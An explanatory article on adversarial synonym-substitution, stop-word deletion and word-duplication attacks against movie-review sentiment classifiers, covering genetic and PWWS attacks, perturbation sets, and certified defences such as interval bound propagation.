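# Synonym substitution, stop-word deletion and word duplication as attacks on movie-review sentiment classifiers

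## Sentiment classifiers and sets of allowed edits

A sentiment classifier is a program that labels the opinion in a text, most often as positive or negative. Movie reviews have long been the standard test material, partly because reviewers tend to include a star rating, which can be used as the correct label. Classifiers do well on ordinary reviews but can do much worse on deliberately edited ones. Replacing a few words with synonyms, deleting a "the" or repeating a word may cause a classifier to give the opposite label to a review it had labelled correctly, although none of these edits seems to change the reviewer's opinion.

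Researchers treat synonym substitution, stop-word deletion and word duplication as attacks and measure how well a sentiment classifier withstands them. The result depends on which edits the researchers decided to allow beforehand.

### From words to a label

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) represents a review x as a sequence of words x₁, x₂ and so on, with a label y of 1 for positive or −1 for negative. Neural networks compute with numbers, so each classifier first replaces every word with a word embedding, a list of numbers representing that word. The initial embeddings each contain 300 numbers. The simplest classifier averages the embeddings of all the words in the review and passes the average through a small network, which outputs a single number whose sign determines the predicted label. Jia and colleagues also built a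 convolutional network (CNN), which combines neighbouring words before the averaging, and a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes the words in order.

The numbers in an embedding come from training, and words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar numbers. Maas, Daly and colleagues (2011), in *Learning Word Vectors for Sentiment Analysis*, measured the closeness of two words by the cosine of the angle between their lists of numbers, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. In the version of their model that also trained on star ratings, the words closest to "lackluster" were "lame", "laughable", "unimaginative", "uninspired" and "awful". But an embedding based on context alone can fail to separate praise from criticism, because people use much the same sentences for both. Maas and colleagues point out that such a model places "wonderful" near "amazing"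 but does not capture that both are the opposite of "terrible". Socher, Perelygin and colleagues (2013), in *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank*, describe the same problem for antonyms in general. Replacing a word with its nearest neighbour in such an embedding may therefore turn praise into criticism.

### Two collections of reviews

Most of the experiments use one of two collections. Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset*, usually called IMDB after the Internet Movie Database, contains 25,000 labelled reviews for training and 25,000 for testing. These are whole reviews of a paragraph or more, and some run to hundreds of words. Maas and colleagues, who built the collection, counted scores of 4 or less out of 10 as negative and 7 or more as positive, and left out reviews with scores in between. Half the reviews are positive, so random guessing gives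 50% accuracy.

No film appears in both the training and the test half. Maas and colleagues found that, in each of the usual splits of an older collection of 2,000 reviews, about half the test reviews had the same film and label as a review in the training set. A classifier could score well on that collection by memorising the names of characters.

SST-2, the two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, consists of single sentences. Socher and colleagues took 11,855 sentences from reviews on the website Rotten Tomatoes, used a parser to break them into 215,154 phrases, and had three people rate each phrase on a slider from very negative to very positive. SST-2 omits the neutral sentences, leaving 6,920 for training, 872 for tuning and 1,821 for testing. Some copies have much larger training sets. *Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training*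 (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2020) uses one with 67,349 examples, which include labelled phrases as well as whole sentences.

An IMDB label is based on the score the writer gave the film, while an SST-2 label records how readers judged the sentiment of a sentence out of context. This difference hardly matters for ordinary testing, but it matters more for an edited review because no writer gave the edited text a score.

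### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input that the classifier gets wrong after a slight change that should not matter. Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2021), in *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs*, name synonym substitution and word duplication as typical changes. Jia and colleagues report that their ordinary CNN labelled an IMDB review containing the words "I've finally found a movie worse than" negative, but labelled it positive after "discovered" replaced "found".

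A threat model states the adversary's goal, the adversary's knowledge and the edits the adversary may make. Here the goal is a wrong label. The adversary's knowledge can range from full access to the network's internal values to only being able to submit texts and see the output. The permitted edits matter most, because the task is trivial without some limit on them. An adversary could replace a positive review with a negative one, and the classifier would be right to change its label.

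The limit is easy to state for images because pixels are numbers. Most of the work on adversarial images allows every image z in which each pixel differs from the corresponding pixel of x by at most some small amount ε, or uses a limit of a similar form. With a small enough ε, a person can barely tell the two images apart. Words can't be changed by small amounts in this way, since no word lies one per cent of the way from "good" to "bad".

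Edit distance measures how far apart two texts are by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. *AdaptDel* (2025) describes a way to certify classifiers against every change within a given edit distance. But edit distance doesn't measure how much those changes affect the meaning. Socher and colleagues give a sentence that calls a film "one of the most compelling variations on this theme". Replacing "most" with "least" turns the praise into a complaint, although the edit distance is only one word. Replacing five words with harmless synonyms gives a distance of five and may leave the opinion unchanged.

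Distance between embeddings is not enough to define the allowed edits either. Nearly all the points close to the embedding of "good" correspond to no word, and some of the nearby words may be antonyms. So researchers list the allowed edits explicitly. They often use distance to build the list. For example, *S-GBT* (2026) defines a word's synonyms as its k nearest neighbours in an embedding space, within a fixed cut-off. The adversary can then make only the listed edits.

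### The perturbation set S(x)

The edits in question here are of three kinds.

- Synonym substitution (SubSyn) replaces a word with one from a fixed list of words of similar meaning. "The plot is dull" becomes "The plot is boring".
- Stop-word deletion (DelStop) removes a very common word that carries little content of its own, such as "the", "a" or "of". "The ending saves the film" becomes "The ending saves film".
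- Word duplication (Dup) writes a word twice in a row. "A warm and funny script" becomes "A warm and funny funny script".

The permitted edits and the limit on how many the adversary may combine determine a perturbation set S(x) for every text x. This set, which many papers call the "perturbation space", contains x itself and every edited version the adversary can choose. Take "The plot is dull" again. Suppose that "boring" is the only listed synonym for "dull", that "the" and "is" count as stop words, that the adversary may double any word, and that at most one edit is allowed. Then S(x) has eight members: the original, one version with "boring", two with a stop word missing and four with a doubled word.

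S(x) is rarely this small. If each word of a twenty-word sentence has two synonyms and the adversary may replace any number of words, each position offers three choices and S(x) has 3²⁰ members, about 3.5 billion. For whole IMDB reviews, Jia and colleagues put the median size at 10³¹ under their own synonym lists.

A classifier F is robust on a review x with label y if F(z) = y for every z in S(x). The label must be correct as well as constant, so a classifier that labels a positive review negative, both before and after any allowed edit, is stable on that review but not robust.

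Robustness in this sense is worth having only if every text in S(x) deserves the label y, an assumption called label preservation. Whether it holds depends on the edits and the people who read them, not on the classifier. Zhang and colleagues build the assumption into their definition in the 2020 paper, where a perturbation space is a set of strings that should all receive the same classification. Jia and colleagues are more careful, choosing substitutions so that the new text is "likely to be grammatical and have the same label".

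A set of allowed edits can easily break the assumption. Maas and colleagues kept stop words in their training texts because some of them, particularly negating words, signal sentiment. If the stop words that may be deleted include "not", then S(x) for "The film is not good" contains "The film is good". A classifier that labels both sentences correctly then counts as a failure. To count as robust, it would have to label the second sentence negative, so high robustness on such a set would be a defect.

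Milder edits can probably alter a review's tone slightly without changing whether it is positive or negative in these two collections, since both leave out the middle of the scale. A review that gave a film two stars out of ten would presumably still sound negative with "bad" in place of "dreadful". A similar edit might change the sentiment of a lukewarm review, but neither test set has many of those.

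### Four ways to count correct answers

Papers on these attacks report four kinds of accuracy, which are easy to confuse because all are percentages of the same test set. Clean accuracy is the share of unedited test texts that the classifier labels correctly. Accuracy under attack is the share it still labels correctly after a given search method has tried to change the label. Exhaustive accuracy is the share for which it labels every member of S(x) correctly. Certified accuracy is the share for which this has been proved.

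Suppose that a classifier faces ten reviews, with the following results.

| Reviews | Original text | Search attack | All of S(x) | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | right | finds no error | all right | succeeds |
| 5 and 6 | right | finds no error | all right | fails |
| 7 | right | finds no error | some wrong | fails |
| 8 and 9 | right | finds an error | some wrong | fails |
| 10 | wrong | wrong from the start | some wrong | fails |
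| Accuracy | 90% | 70% | 60% | 40% |

Clean accuracy is 90%, because the classifier gets only review 10 wrong before any edits. The attack also causes errors on reviews 8 and 9, which lowers accuracy to 70%. Exhaustive accuracy is 60%, because review 7 also has an edit in its perturbation set that causes an error, though the attack missed it. An attack tests only a sample of a large set and may well miss the one edit that works. The classifier is right on every allowed edit of reviews 5 and 6, but the proof still fails, because the usual proof methods use bounds that cover more than the texts in S(x), and the excess can include points that the classifier would get wrong.

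The order of the four figures holds beyond this example, provided that S(x) includes x. If a valid proof exists for a review, every member of S(x) gets the right label, so certified accuracy cannot exceed exhaustive accuracy. If every member gets the right label, an attack restricted to S(x) cannot find an error, so exhaustive accuracy cannot exceed accuracy under attack. If the attack finds no error, the classifier must have labelled the original correctly, because the original is one of the texts the attack can choose, so accuracy under attack cannot exceed clean accuracy. If S(x) did not include x, a classifier could get the original wrong and all the edited versions right, and its accuracy under attack could exceed its clean accuracy.

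The ordering also depends on all four figures referring to the same classifier and perturbation set. Certified accuracy for a short synonym list may exceed accuracy under attack for a long one. Some proof methods also change the classifier. *CluCERT* (2025), which concerns large language models, replaces the classifier f with a smoothed version g, which outputs the label that f gives most often over many random rewordings of the input. The certificate then applies only to g.

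Exhaustive accuracy is the ideal measure because it does not depend on anyone's skill at searching. Zhang and colleagues (2020) prefer it for this reason and keep their perturbation sets small enough to check every member. A typical review has 10³¹ versions, too many to check, but accuracy under attack gives an upper bound on exhaustive accuracy and certified accuracy gives a lower bound. Jia and colleagues trained a CNN for robustness on IMDB and measured 81% clean accuracy, 75.0% under attack and 74.2% certified, the last two on 1,000 test reviews. Its exhaustive accuracy on those reviews must therefore lie between 74.2% and 75.0%. Their ordinary CNN had 89% clean accuracy, 7.9% under attack and 0.1% certified.

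## The 2018 genetic attack and where its synonyms come from

A synonym-substitution attack needs substitutes for each word and a way to choose among them. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) took substitutes from a modified word embedding and chose among them with a genetic algorithm, a search procedure loosely modelled on natural selection. The attack changed the classifier's label for 97% of the IMDB reviews they tried it on, and several later papers use it as a baseline.

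In this attack, the attacker can only submit a text and see the predicted label and the classifier's confidence in it. The attacker can use the confidence to tell whether an edit that didn't change the label still moved the classifier closer to the wrong one.

### Finding a substitute for one word

The attack repeats one basic step, which replaces a single word. The program picks the word at random, leaving out common articles and prepositions. The more close neighbours a word has in the embedding, the likelier the program is to pick it. Then:

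1. The program looks up the eight nearest words in the embedding and discards any at a distance of more than 0.5.
2. A language model, which estimates how probable a sequence of words is, scores each remaining candidate in its place in the sentence. The program keeps the four most probable.
3. The program submits the review to the classifier with each of these candidates in turn, and chooses the one that gives the wrong label the highest probability.

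The language model removes about 65% of the candidates on average, according to *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble* (2020). It also makes the perturbation set S(x) hard to write down, because it scores each candidate in the current text, including any earlier edits. A substitute that passes beside one word may fail once that word has changed, so S(x) is not simply every combination of words from fixed lists.

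### Moving "good" away from "bad"

The first step would be useless with an ordinary embedding, which gives "good" and "bad" similar numbers because reviewers use them in the same kinds of sentence. In *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016) found the same problem in GloVe, a widely used set of embeddings, where the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" included "cheaper" and "inexpensive".

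Their remedy, counter-fitting, adjusts a finished embedding with the help of dictionaries. They collected 12,802 pairs of antonyms and 31,828 pairs of synonyms from two lexical databases. The distance d between two words is 1 minus their cosine. If d is the distance before the adjustment and d′ the distance after it, the procedure looks for new lists of numbers that minimise the sum of three costs:

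- for each pair of antonyms, max(0, 1 − d′);
- for each pair of synonyms, d′;
- for each pair of words that were close neighbours to begin with, max(0, d′ − d).

Suppose "good" and "bad" start with a cosine of 0.7, and so a distance of 0.3. Because they are antonyms, they add 0.7 to the total penalty. That amount shrinks as the procedure moves them apart and reaches zero at a distance of 1, where their vectors are at right angles. The second penalty pulls synonyms together. The third grows when words that started as neighbours drift apart, so a word that moves tends to take its neighbours with it, and pairs that appear in neither dictionary list can change too.

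After counter-fitting, the nearest neighbours of "expensive" were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". The antonyms were gone, but "afford" could hardly replace "expensive" in a sentence. Mrkšić and colleagues also listed eight pairs that another embedding had wrongly treated as near-synonyms. Counter-fitting corrected four of them, including "sunset" and "sunrise", but not "dinner" and "breakfast" or "groom" and "bride". So the distance limit in the 2018 attack does not guarantee that every candidate is a synonym.

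### The genetic search

The program applies the one-word step to the original review 60 times, producing a first generation of 60 edited versions. A version's fitness is the probability that the classifier assigns to the wrong label. If the classifier gives the fittest version the wrong label, the search stops and returns that version.

Otherwise the program copies the fittest version unchanged into the next generation and creates 59 new ones. For each new version, it picks two parents at random, favouring fitter ones, and takes each word from one parent or the other with equal probability, a step called crossover. If one parent has "regarded" in place of "considered" and the other has "youngsters" in place of "kids", about a quarter of their children will inherit both edits. The one-word step then mutates each child by making another substitution.

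An attack counts as a failure if it hasn't succeeded after 20 generations or if it changes more than 20% of the words. For a 100-word review, the 20% limit gives a budget δ of 20 substitutions.

Alzantot and colleagues attacked an LSTM that labelled 90% of the IMDB test reviews correctly. They drew 1,000 of these correctly labelled reviews and limited them to 100 words, although IMDB reviews average 229. The attack succeeded on 97% of the sample and changed 14.7% of the words on average. If the classifier's clean accuracy was also 90% on texts of this length, its accuracy under attack was about 3%.

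One published example is a negative review containing the phrase "terrible acting, terrible plot, and terrible choice of actors". The program replaced the first two instances of "terrible" with "horrific" and the third with "horrifying", and also made the substitutions for "considered" and "kids" mentioned above. The classifier had labelled the original review negative with 78% confidence, but it labelled the edited version positive with 59.8% confidence. The new wording is no more favourable to the film, and in a test with volunteers, most responses to the edited reviews matched the original labels. Some other successful attacks needed far fewer changes. In one review, replacing "trite" with "petty" was enough, though the classifier had begun with only 50.5% confidence in the correct label.

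Alzantot and colleagues also ran the one-word step repeatedly on a single text, with no population or crossover, to find out how much the genetic search contributed. This simpler method succeeded on only 52% of reviews and changed 19% of the words. It drew substitutes from the same source, so the difference from the full genetic attack is due to the search. But it was a weak baseline because it still picked the words to replace at random.

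### WordNet and PWWS

*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) describes PWWS, an attack that takes its synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning. For every word, the program finds the synonym that most reduces the probability of the correct label. It also measures the word's saliency, which is how far that probability falls when an "unknown word" marker replaces the word. It combines the two figures into a score and replaces words in order of score until the label changes, with no limit on how many it replaces.

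On a bidirectional LSTM classifying IMDB reviews, PWWS reduced accuracy from 84.86% to 2.00% by replacing 3.38% of the words. Ren and colleagues also tried other methods with the same substitutes. Choosing synonyms at random reduced accuracy to 37.79%. Choosing the most damaging synonym for each word, but replacing words in the order they appeared in the review, reduced it to 3.57%. Most of the gain over random replacement therefore came from testing the synonyms on the classifier, and PWWS's ordering of the words added little on this model. The ordering made more difference on a CNN, where PWWS reduced accuracy to 5.50% by replacing 3.81% of the words, while replacing words in review order reduced it to 10.00% and changed 15.06% of them.

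WordNet lists separate synonyms for each sense of a word, but the attack does not check which sense the reviewer meant. Among the random replacements, "story" in "love story" became "taradiddle", an old word for a lie, and "makes no sense" became "makes no mother". Even a plausible synonym can change the opinion. PWWS changed the label of one positive review to negative by replacing "funny" with "laughable".

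PWWS also replaces names and numbers, which causes a worse problem because it can change the reviewer's own score, the best evidence of what the label should be. It replaces each name or number with the most frequent item of the same type that does not occur in texts with the correct label. For negative reviews, the substitute number was 7. PWWS put this 7 into the score of a review that had rated the film "1/10", and the classifier changed the review's label to positive.

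### Sememes and masked language models

A sememe is a basic unit of meaning, and HowNet is a database that describes more than 100,000 English and Chinese words using about 2,000 sememes. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) allows one word to replace another if they are the same part of speech and a sense of one has the same sememes as a sense of the other. On IMDB, this gave an average of 13.92 substitutes per word, compared with 3.55 from WordNet and 3.44 from the 2018 attack's combination of embeddings and language model.

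Methods that give more substitutes also give looser synonyms. WordNet gave no substitutes for "pie". The embedding method's substitutes included "tart", "pizza" and "shoemaker", and the sememe method gave 63 words, including "cheese", "popcorn" and "ham". Few people would call cheese a synonym of pie, although the swap probably has little effect on a review's sentiment.

Superlatives matter more to a reviewer's opinion. Zang and colleagues print the results of three complete attacks on two IMDB reviews, one of which calls a film the "best" Oliver Stone flick while the other places a film among the "worst" of its genre. The three attacks used these substitutes:

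| Source of substitutes | "best" became | "worst" became |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted embeddings and language model | higher | biggest |
| WordNet | respectable | tough |
| Sememes | bestest | seediest |

"Bestest" keeps the praise but is not standard English, while "respectable" is much weaker praise. "One of the biggest films" is no longer a complaint, even though this substitute came from embeddings adjusted to keep antonyms apart. All six edits helped change a label, and they count equally towards a success rate.

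Attackers can also take candidate replacements from a masked language model such as BERT, which learned to predict missing words from the words around them. *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Text Attacks* (2021) describes BERT-ATTACK, which does this and also hides words to measure how much each one matters to the classifier. Another attack, BAE, hides the word it is going to replace and uses BERT's predictions for the gap. These predictions usually suit the grammar, but the context may reveal little about the hidden word. With "best" hidden, the phrase about the Oliver Stone film would fit "worst" just as well. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) gives an example in which BAE changed a "powerful" piece of filmmaking into a "short" one, which removed the compliment but left the sentence fluent.

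### Two reasons for a high success rate

An attack can succeed more often because its search is better or because it has more edits to choose from. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, separated these effects by running the same search methods on three sources of substitutes. One of their tests used an LSTM and 500 sentences from MR, a collection of short movie-review texts. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

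| Search method | Embeddings | WordNet | HowNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in random order | 34.4 | 71.8 | 68.0 |
| PWWS order | 37.6 | 73.4 | 86.2 |
| Greedy | 38.4 | 74.2 | 87.6 |
| Genetic | 39.0 | 76.0 | 88.6 |
| Particle swarm | 39.0 | 76.6 | 89.0 |

The greedy method tries every possible substitution, keeps the best and repeats. Particle swarm optimisation, which Zang and colleagues introduced along with their sememe substitutes, also works with 60 versions of the text. It stores the best form each version has taken and the best form found by any of them, and copies words from these into the current versions. It also makes random substitutions, but less often the more a version differs from the original, and never once half its words have changed.

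The genetic search's success rate ranged from 39.0% with embeddings to 88.6% with HowNet. With embeddings, the best search method beat random order by less than five percentage points. The choice of search method made a large difference only with HowNet, presumably because a larger set of substitutes gives a poor method more ways to miss the right edit. These comparisons don't completely isolate the effect of the word lists, since Yoo and colleagues used somewhat different similarity checks for each source. Even so, the genetic algorithm may be unnecessary. With embeddings, the greedy method came within 0.6 percentage points of its success rate while using 29 classifier queries per successful attack instead of 375.

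The search counted for more in the experiments of Zang and colleagues on SST-2. With embeddings as the source, the particle swarm succeeded on 78.5% of sentences and the genetic search on 67.7%. With the particle swarm as the search, sememes raised the figure from 78.5% to 93.8%. (Their published results for sememes with the genetic search are identical in all six tests to those for embeddings with the particle swarm. This is probably a copying error, so that combination is best ignored.)

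The limits on which synonyms an attack takes from a source can matter as much as the choice of source. Zang and colleagues reran the 2018 attack on SST-2 with 20 neighbours per word instead of 8, a distance limit of 1 instead of 0.5, and ten words kept by the language model instead of four. Success against the same classifier rose from 67.7% to 90.3%, but readers judged that fewer of the edited sentences kept their original sentiment. The gain came from a larger perturbation set rather than a better search, and more of the sentences in that set no longer matched their original label.

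The genetic attack has no single success rate. Alzantot and colleagues reported 97% on shortened IMDB reviews, Zang and colleagues 86.9% on IMDB with a different LSTM and a 25% limit on changed words, and Yoo and colleagues 39.0% on MR with stricter similarity checks. In *Generating Fluent Adversarial Examples for Natural Languages*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2019) obtained 98.7% on IMDB with up to 6,000 queries per review. They compared it with their own method, which used fewer queries and reached up to 99.9% but did not require a replacement to have a similar meaning. On a different task, their method changed a device near a man's "mouth" to one near his "car". Yoo and colleagues single out this comparison as unfair and could not reproduce the results.

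Different versions of PWWS can also make different edits. The one in TextAttack, an open-source library of attacks, substitutes words using WordNet and has rules about stop words and repeated changes to a word. It has no separate step for names and numbers, so it would not have put the 7 into the reviewer's score.

### GAversary

In 2026, Singh and colleagues introduced another genetic attack, GAversary. It keeps the population, crossover and selection by fitness much as they were in 2018 and mainly changes the mutation. Alzantot and colleagues took the nearest neighbours of the original word and used the context only to filter them. GAversary hides the word, estimates an embedding for the gap from up to four words on either side, and looks for the words nearest to that estimate. Like the older attack, it uses the classifier's response to choose among the candidates. It does not require the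 new word to have the same part of speech as the original or a similar meaning.

On MR, GAversary reduced the accuracy of a CNN from 76.83% to 5.82% and that of an LSTM from 77.86% to 7.04%, so it succeeded on about 92% and 91% of the sentences they had labelled correctly. BAE reduced their accuracy less, to 27.58% and 24.95%, but it changed only 12.85% and 11.75% of the words, compared with 21.37% and 20.42% for GAversary. In a 20-word sentence, that is two or three words instead of about four.

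Some of GAversary's substitutions are closer to the original than BAE's. It replaced "powerful" with "emphatic", and "tears" with "crying" where BAE chose "greed". Others are plainly wrong, such as "naturally whopping" for "naturally dramatic" and "per screen" for "the screen". Singh and colleagues did not run the 2018 attack for comparison or give BAE's search the same substitutes as GAversary's. Their results show that GAversary as a whole changes more labels than BAE, but not how much of the difference comes from the genetic search and how much from the looser choice of words.

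## Every word replaceable at once

The perturbation set of the 2018 genetic attack is hard to specify because each edit affects which edits may follow. A proof that covers every perturbation requires a clearly defined set. In 2019, Jia and colleagues defined such a set by giving each word in a review its own list of substitutes and letting the adversary choose from all the lists at once.

### Lists fixed from the original review

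S(x,i) is the list of allowed choices for the i-th word of the review x, including the original word xᵢ. The perturbation set S(x) contains every text formed by choosing one word from each list in order, so the adversary may change any number of words. If a sentence has five replaceable words with three synonyms each, there are four choices at each of those positions and S(x) has 4⁵ = 1,024 members. For one IMDB review, S(x) had 10²⁷¹ members.

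Jia and colleagues used the same candidates as the genetic attack, a word's eight nearest neighbours in a counter-fitted embedding, within a distance limit. A language model then scored the text from six words before the position to six words after it, once with the original word and once with the candidate. They dropped a candidate if it lowered the log probability by more than 5. If these are natural logarithms, a candidate could make the passage nearly 150 times less probable and still pass.

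All of this scoring uses the original review, so one substitution can't permit or rule out another. The adversary also can't replace the same word repeatedly, moving further from its meaning each time, as the genetic attack could. For example, "movie" can become "film", but it can't then become a neighbour of "film" that isn't on the fixed list for "movie". The language model also needs to run only once per candidate instead of at every step of the search.

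However, nothing checks how two substitutes read together. One published attack on an ordinary CNN changed "shines in this beautiful movie" to "stars in this handsome movie", which drops the praise for Jim Carrey's performance. In a negative review, "worst" became "toughest" and "bad" became "wicked". Fixed lists determine exactly which texts are in S(x), but they do not ensure that the original label is right for all of them.

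Giving all the words on a list the same embedding would be a simple way to make a classifier robust, but Jia and colleagues found that it would lose a good deal of information. If "movie" shares an embedding with "film", it must also share one with the neighbours of "film", so the groups keep growing. Of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary, 19,122 ended up in a single group, which included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

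### Interval bound propagation

No one can run a classifier on 10³¹ versions of a review, but interval bound propagation can calculate limits on the classifier's output for all of them together. It carries a lower and an upper bound through the network, one layer at a time.

Suppose each word's embedding is a single number, 0.10 for "movie" and 0.15 for "film". The review is just the word "movie", and its only substitute is "film". The correct label is positive, which the classifier predicts when its final score is above zero.

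1. The smallest interval that contains both embeddings is [0.10, 0.15].
2. A linear layer computes 2v − 0.25 from the embedding v. The two ends become −0.05 and 0.05.
3. A ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged, turns this into [0, 0.05].
4. The output layer computes the score 0.10 − r from the result r. The largest r now gives the smallest score, so the interval for the score is [0.05, 0.10].

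The whole interval is above zero, so the classifier must label both words positive.

The argument is sound because each interval contains every value that its layer can produce from the interval before it. The first interval contains the embeddings of all the allowed words, so the last contains all their scores. The same holds for layers with many inputs. If input j lies between lⱼ and uⱼ and a linear layer multiplies it by aⱼ and adds a constant b, the output interval has its centre at b + Σ aⱼ(lⱼ + uⱼ)/2 and extends Σ |aⱼ|(uⱼ − lⱼ)/2 to either side. An LSTM also multiplies pairs of uncertain quantities, and for each pair the method computes the four products of their end points and keeps the smallest and the largest.

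In a real review, each word contributes an interval for each number in its embedding, and these intervals form a box around the words on its list. The adversary's choice at one position doesn't restrict the choice at any other, so the network can process all the boxes together, and the amount of computation doesn't depend on the number of combinations. Jia and colleagues computed the certificates for 1,000 reviews in 5 seconds, while the genetic attack took more than three hours on the same reviews.

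However, the bounds are loose, partly because a box contains points that correspond to no word. For example, if each embedding has two numbers and the words are at (0, 0) and (1, 1), the smallest box containing both is a square that also includes (0, 1) and (1, 0). The proof has to hold at those corners as well.

The interval is also loose because the calculation treats related quantities as independent. Suppose the same two words are fed to a network with two units, a = ReLU(2v) and b = ReLU(2v − 0.05), whose score is a − b. Both words score 0.05. But the interval for a is [0.20, 0.30] and the interval for b is [0.15, 0.25], so the calculated interval for the score is [−0.05, 0.15]. Its lower end combines the smallest a, from "movie", with the largest b, from "film". The proof therefore fails even though the classifier is right on both words. This looseness can build up over a long calculation,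 which probably explains why LSTMs are harder to certify than CNNs.

### Training on the bound

On an ordinary network the bounds are almost useless, so Jia and colleagues trained networks to have tight ones. Training normally adjusts a network to reduce its loss, a measure of how wrong its output is. The interval for the score also gives an upper bound on the loss for any text in S(x). Jia and colleagues minimised

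(1 − κ) × (loss on the original review) + κ × (upper bound on the loss over S(x)),

and raised κ gradually from 0 to 0.8. A network can lower the second term by giving the right answer on more edited texts, or by computing its answer in a way that leaves less slack in the intervals.

Two further measures raised certified accuracy. At the start of training, they shrank each box towards the original word, then let it grow to full size. With full-size boxes from the start, the CNN's certified accuracy was about five points lower. They added a trainable layer that rearranges the embeddings before the program draws boxes around them. Without it, no CNN got above 52.2% certified accuracy on the reviews they used for tuning.

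For comparison, they trained some networks normally and others with data augmentation, which added four randomly edited copies of each training review. They then ran the genetic attack on 1,000 IMDB test reviews, with 60 versions per generation and 40 rounds of search. The averaging model in the table is the simplest of their three classifiers.

| Training | Model | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
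|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Averaging | 9.6% | 0.8% |
| Normal | CNN | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Normal | LSTM | 6.9% | 0.0% |
| Data augmentation | Averaging | 34.6% | 3.5% |
| Data augmentation | CNN | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| Data augmentation | LSTM | 33.0% | 0.0% |
| On the bound | Averaging | 70.5% | 68.9% |
| On the bound | CNN | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| On the bound | LSTM | 64.7% | 63.0% |

Training on random copies helps, but a few draws from such an enormous set will rarely include the most damaging combinations. Even with 64 copies per review, augmentation produced much less robustness than training on the bound. The tiny certified figures for augmented networks are a poor measure of their robustness, since the exhaustive accuracy of the augmented CNN could be anywhere between 0.3% and 35.2%.

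Against the CNN trained on the bound, the genetic attack either succeeded by changing a couple of words or failed. Before the attack, this CNN had more than 70% confidence in the correct label for only 14% of the reviews on which the attack succeeded. For the normally trained CNN, the figure was 92%.

Making the CNN this robust lowered its clean accuracy from 89% to 81%. It also labelled only 86% of its training reviews correctly, and making it deeper or wider did not help. Jia and colleagues suggest that better optimisation or tighter bounds might help. The lists may also be part of the cause, because a network that has to give the same label whether a film is the "worst" or the "toughest" of the year can make less use of "worst", which is good evidence in an ordinary review.

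### A budget of three substitutions

In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019), Huang, Stanforth and colleagues applied the same method to single sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, but allowed at most δ substitutions per sentence. They took synonyms from PPDB, a database of paraphrases, and kept those with the same part of speech as the original word. The largest test perturbation set had 49 members for δ = 1, 674 for δ = 2 and 5,136 for δ = 3. These sets are small enough to check in full, so Huang and colleagues could measure exhaustive accuracy directly.

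A budget makes the bounds harder to calculate, because replacing one word now limits how many others can be replaced. Suppose a text has two words, each with a single number as its embedding, and replacing a word changes its number from 0 to 1. If the adversary can replace at most one word (δ = 1), the allowed texts are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The smallest box around them also contains (1, 1), which would require replacing both words. Huang and colleagues instead used a simplex, which here is the triangle with the three allowed texts as its corners. If the first layer adds the two numbers, the box gives an upper bound of 2, while the triangle gives the correct maximum of 1.

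For larger budgets, the method stretches the simplex away from the original text by a factor of δ. With δ = 2, the corners of the triangle move to (2, 0) and (0, 2), and the text (1, 1) lies halfway between them. The stretched triangle contains every allowed text, but also points such as (2, 0) that correspond to no allowed text. From the second layer on, the method uses ordinary intervals.

Huang and colleagues also tested adversarial training, which runs an attack during training and adds the texts it finds to the training data. Their attack was HotFlip, which uses the network's internal values to choose its substitutions. These are their results for small CNNs with up to three synonym substitutions:

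| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under HotFlip | Exhaustive accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 84.8% | 71.3% | 69.8% |
| Data augmentation | 85.4% | 72.7% | 71.6% |
| Adversarial | 85.0% | 76.8% | 74.6% |
| On the bound | 81.7% | 77.2% | 76.5% |

Testing with HotFlip made the adversarially trained network look 2.2 percentage points more robust than it was. The full check found word changes that HotFlip missed. For example, replacing "provides" with "gives" turned a positive label negative, and replacing "fails loudly" with "fails aloud" turned a negative label positive.

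Huang and colleagues argue that adversarial training can give a false sense of security. Their best evidence comes from spelling mistakes, where the adversary could replace up to three letters with neighbouring keys. An adversarially trained network had 74.9% accuracy under HotFlip but only 25.8% exhaustive accuracy, on sets of up to 1.4 million members. The evidence is much weaker for synonyms, where adversarial training beat normal training by 5.5 points under attack and by 4.8 under the exhaustive check. Training on the bound added another 1.9 points of exhaustive accuracy but lost 3.3 points of clean accuracy. A search attack could well miss more on whole reviews with no limit on replacements, where the sets are far larger, but no one can run the exhaustive check there. Jia and colleagues left adversarial training out of their comparison because it would have been too slow.

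Huang and colleagues tightened the bounds by giving the classifier itself counter-fitted embeddings, which place synonyms close together and so make the simplex smaller. For a normally trained network and a single substitution, this increased the number of sentences they could certify by up to 33.2%, but slightly reduced clean accuracy.

### Certificates from random copies

Interval bounds need access to every layer of the network, and they loosen as layers are added. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) avoids both problems by treating the classifier as a black box. The method makes many copies of the review, replaces the words in each copy at random, classifies all the copies and returns the most common label.

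The adversary chooses from a word's synonyms, which are the words with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 in a counter-fitted embedding. The random copies draw from a longer list of up to K words (100 by default), which the method builds by following chains of synonyms and keeping the words closest to the original.

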